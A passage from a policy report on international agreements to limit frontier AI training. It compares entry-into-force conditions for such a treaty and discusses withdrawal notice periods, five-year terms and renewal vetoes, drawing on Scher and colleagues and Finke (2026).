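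In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves important treaties, and it is unlikely to oppose the leadership. China could therefore ratify soon after deciding to, and would then have to wait for the United States to ratify. The clause protects China during that wait, since the agreement's limits would not yet apply to it.

### Comparing the options

| Entry rule | Who could block it | Protection for early joiners | Speed | Verification |
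|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China named | Those two | Strong: neither has to hold back alone | Depends on Washington | Covers most compute at once |
| More than 85% of compute | Those two | Strong | Slower, since states must agree on the figures | Needs a count of chips before entry into force |
| Chip suppliers named | Each supplier | Strong for suppliers, weak for the United States if China stays out | Slow | Good for new chips, poor for existing ones |
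| Middle powers' share of the market | No single state, if the share is modest | Little to give up, but exposed to retaliation | Fast | Can test products but not inspect foreign data centres |
| Reporting first, limits later | No one at first, then the United States and China | Strong, since early duties are cheap | Fast for reporting, uncertain for limits | Builds the register that limits need |

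A high compute threshold gives the two countries the same vetoes as naming them, but it also leaves states to argue over how to measure compute. Its main advantage is diplomatic, so it is worth using only if one of the two objects to being named.

The remaining rules suit different parts of an agreement. Reporting could start once a modest number of states have joined, perhaps including the middle powers. Limits on training need the United States and China, and the chip ban needs the supplier states. If each part had its own condition, a delay by the Netherlands or South Korea would postpone the chip ban, but the United States and China would still be bound by the limits on training.

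If one superpower still preferred to race, the limits would never take effect, and the parties would have only a reporting system. That system would have some value, but governments could point to it as proof that they had acted.

### Expiry and exit

A government deciding whether to ratify will also ask how it can withdraw. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state must hand over or disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking machines. After it leaves, it can still be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence.

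These terms would be hard to enforce against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each superpower shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. Strict terms may also deter governments from joining, because a state that doubts the danger of superintelligence would be giving up its AI industry based on a judgement it might later reverse.

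In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026), a researcher at ETH Zürich, argues for a much shorter notice period. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit training compute, that a few weaker states remain outside, and that no party can switch off another's chips. He worries that an outsider could obtain enough chips to match the leading members and begin to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members who gave four months' notice could resume training by the time the outsider was ready. A 12-month notice period could give the outsider an eight-month start.

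Four months is short but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

Finke's argument depends on who is outside the agreement. If every state that could train a frontier model had joined, he would not include a withdrawal clause. A high entry threshold can therefore partly replace easy exit terms. An agreement that starts with two countries needs a quick way out, while one that starts with all the capable states can be harder to leave. Negotiators could shorten or lengthen the notice period for withdrawal as membership changed. Better monitoring of chips would also help, because members would learn of an outsider's plans before construction began.

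If the United States gave notice that it was leaving the agreement, China could give notice the same day, and the limits on both would end together. Neither would gain an advantage from the length of the notice period, provided both obeyed the limits until it ended. A longer period leaves more time to negotiate, but also more time to prepare in secret. OpenAI needed roughly four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, so a state that secretly started a training run on the day it gave four months' notice could have a new model soon after it left.

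If one superpower leaves, the treaty should release the other at the same moment, so that neither has to hold back alone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, was one that any party could end for all members by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934. If a smaller member, such as a middle power, leaves, the limits and the chip ban should continue. Otherwise, it could escape the ban by bringing down the treaty.

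Finke also recommends a five-year term for the agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A fixed term might win over senators who would not accept a permanent ban.

Finke recognises that the end date has drawbacks. Companies that expected the limits to lapse would spend the last years preparing to train, and they would know exactly when to lobby. The limit would also weaken in the meantime unless the agreement restricted research as well. If training became three times as efficient each year, a training run at the limit after five years would achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start.

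Renewal would bring back the hold-up problem. If every party must agree to an extension after five years, even a member that could not block entry into force could block renewal. Finke suggests naming a smaller group whose consent would be enough for the agreement to move to its next phase. If that group were the United States and China, only the two states that could block entry into force could block renewal. The treaty could also continue unless one of the two gave notice, so a government that wanted to end it would have to do so openly rather than let it lapse.
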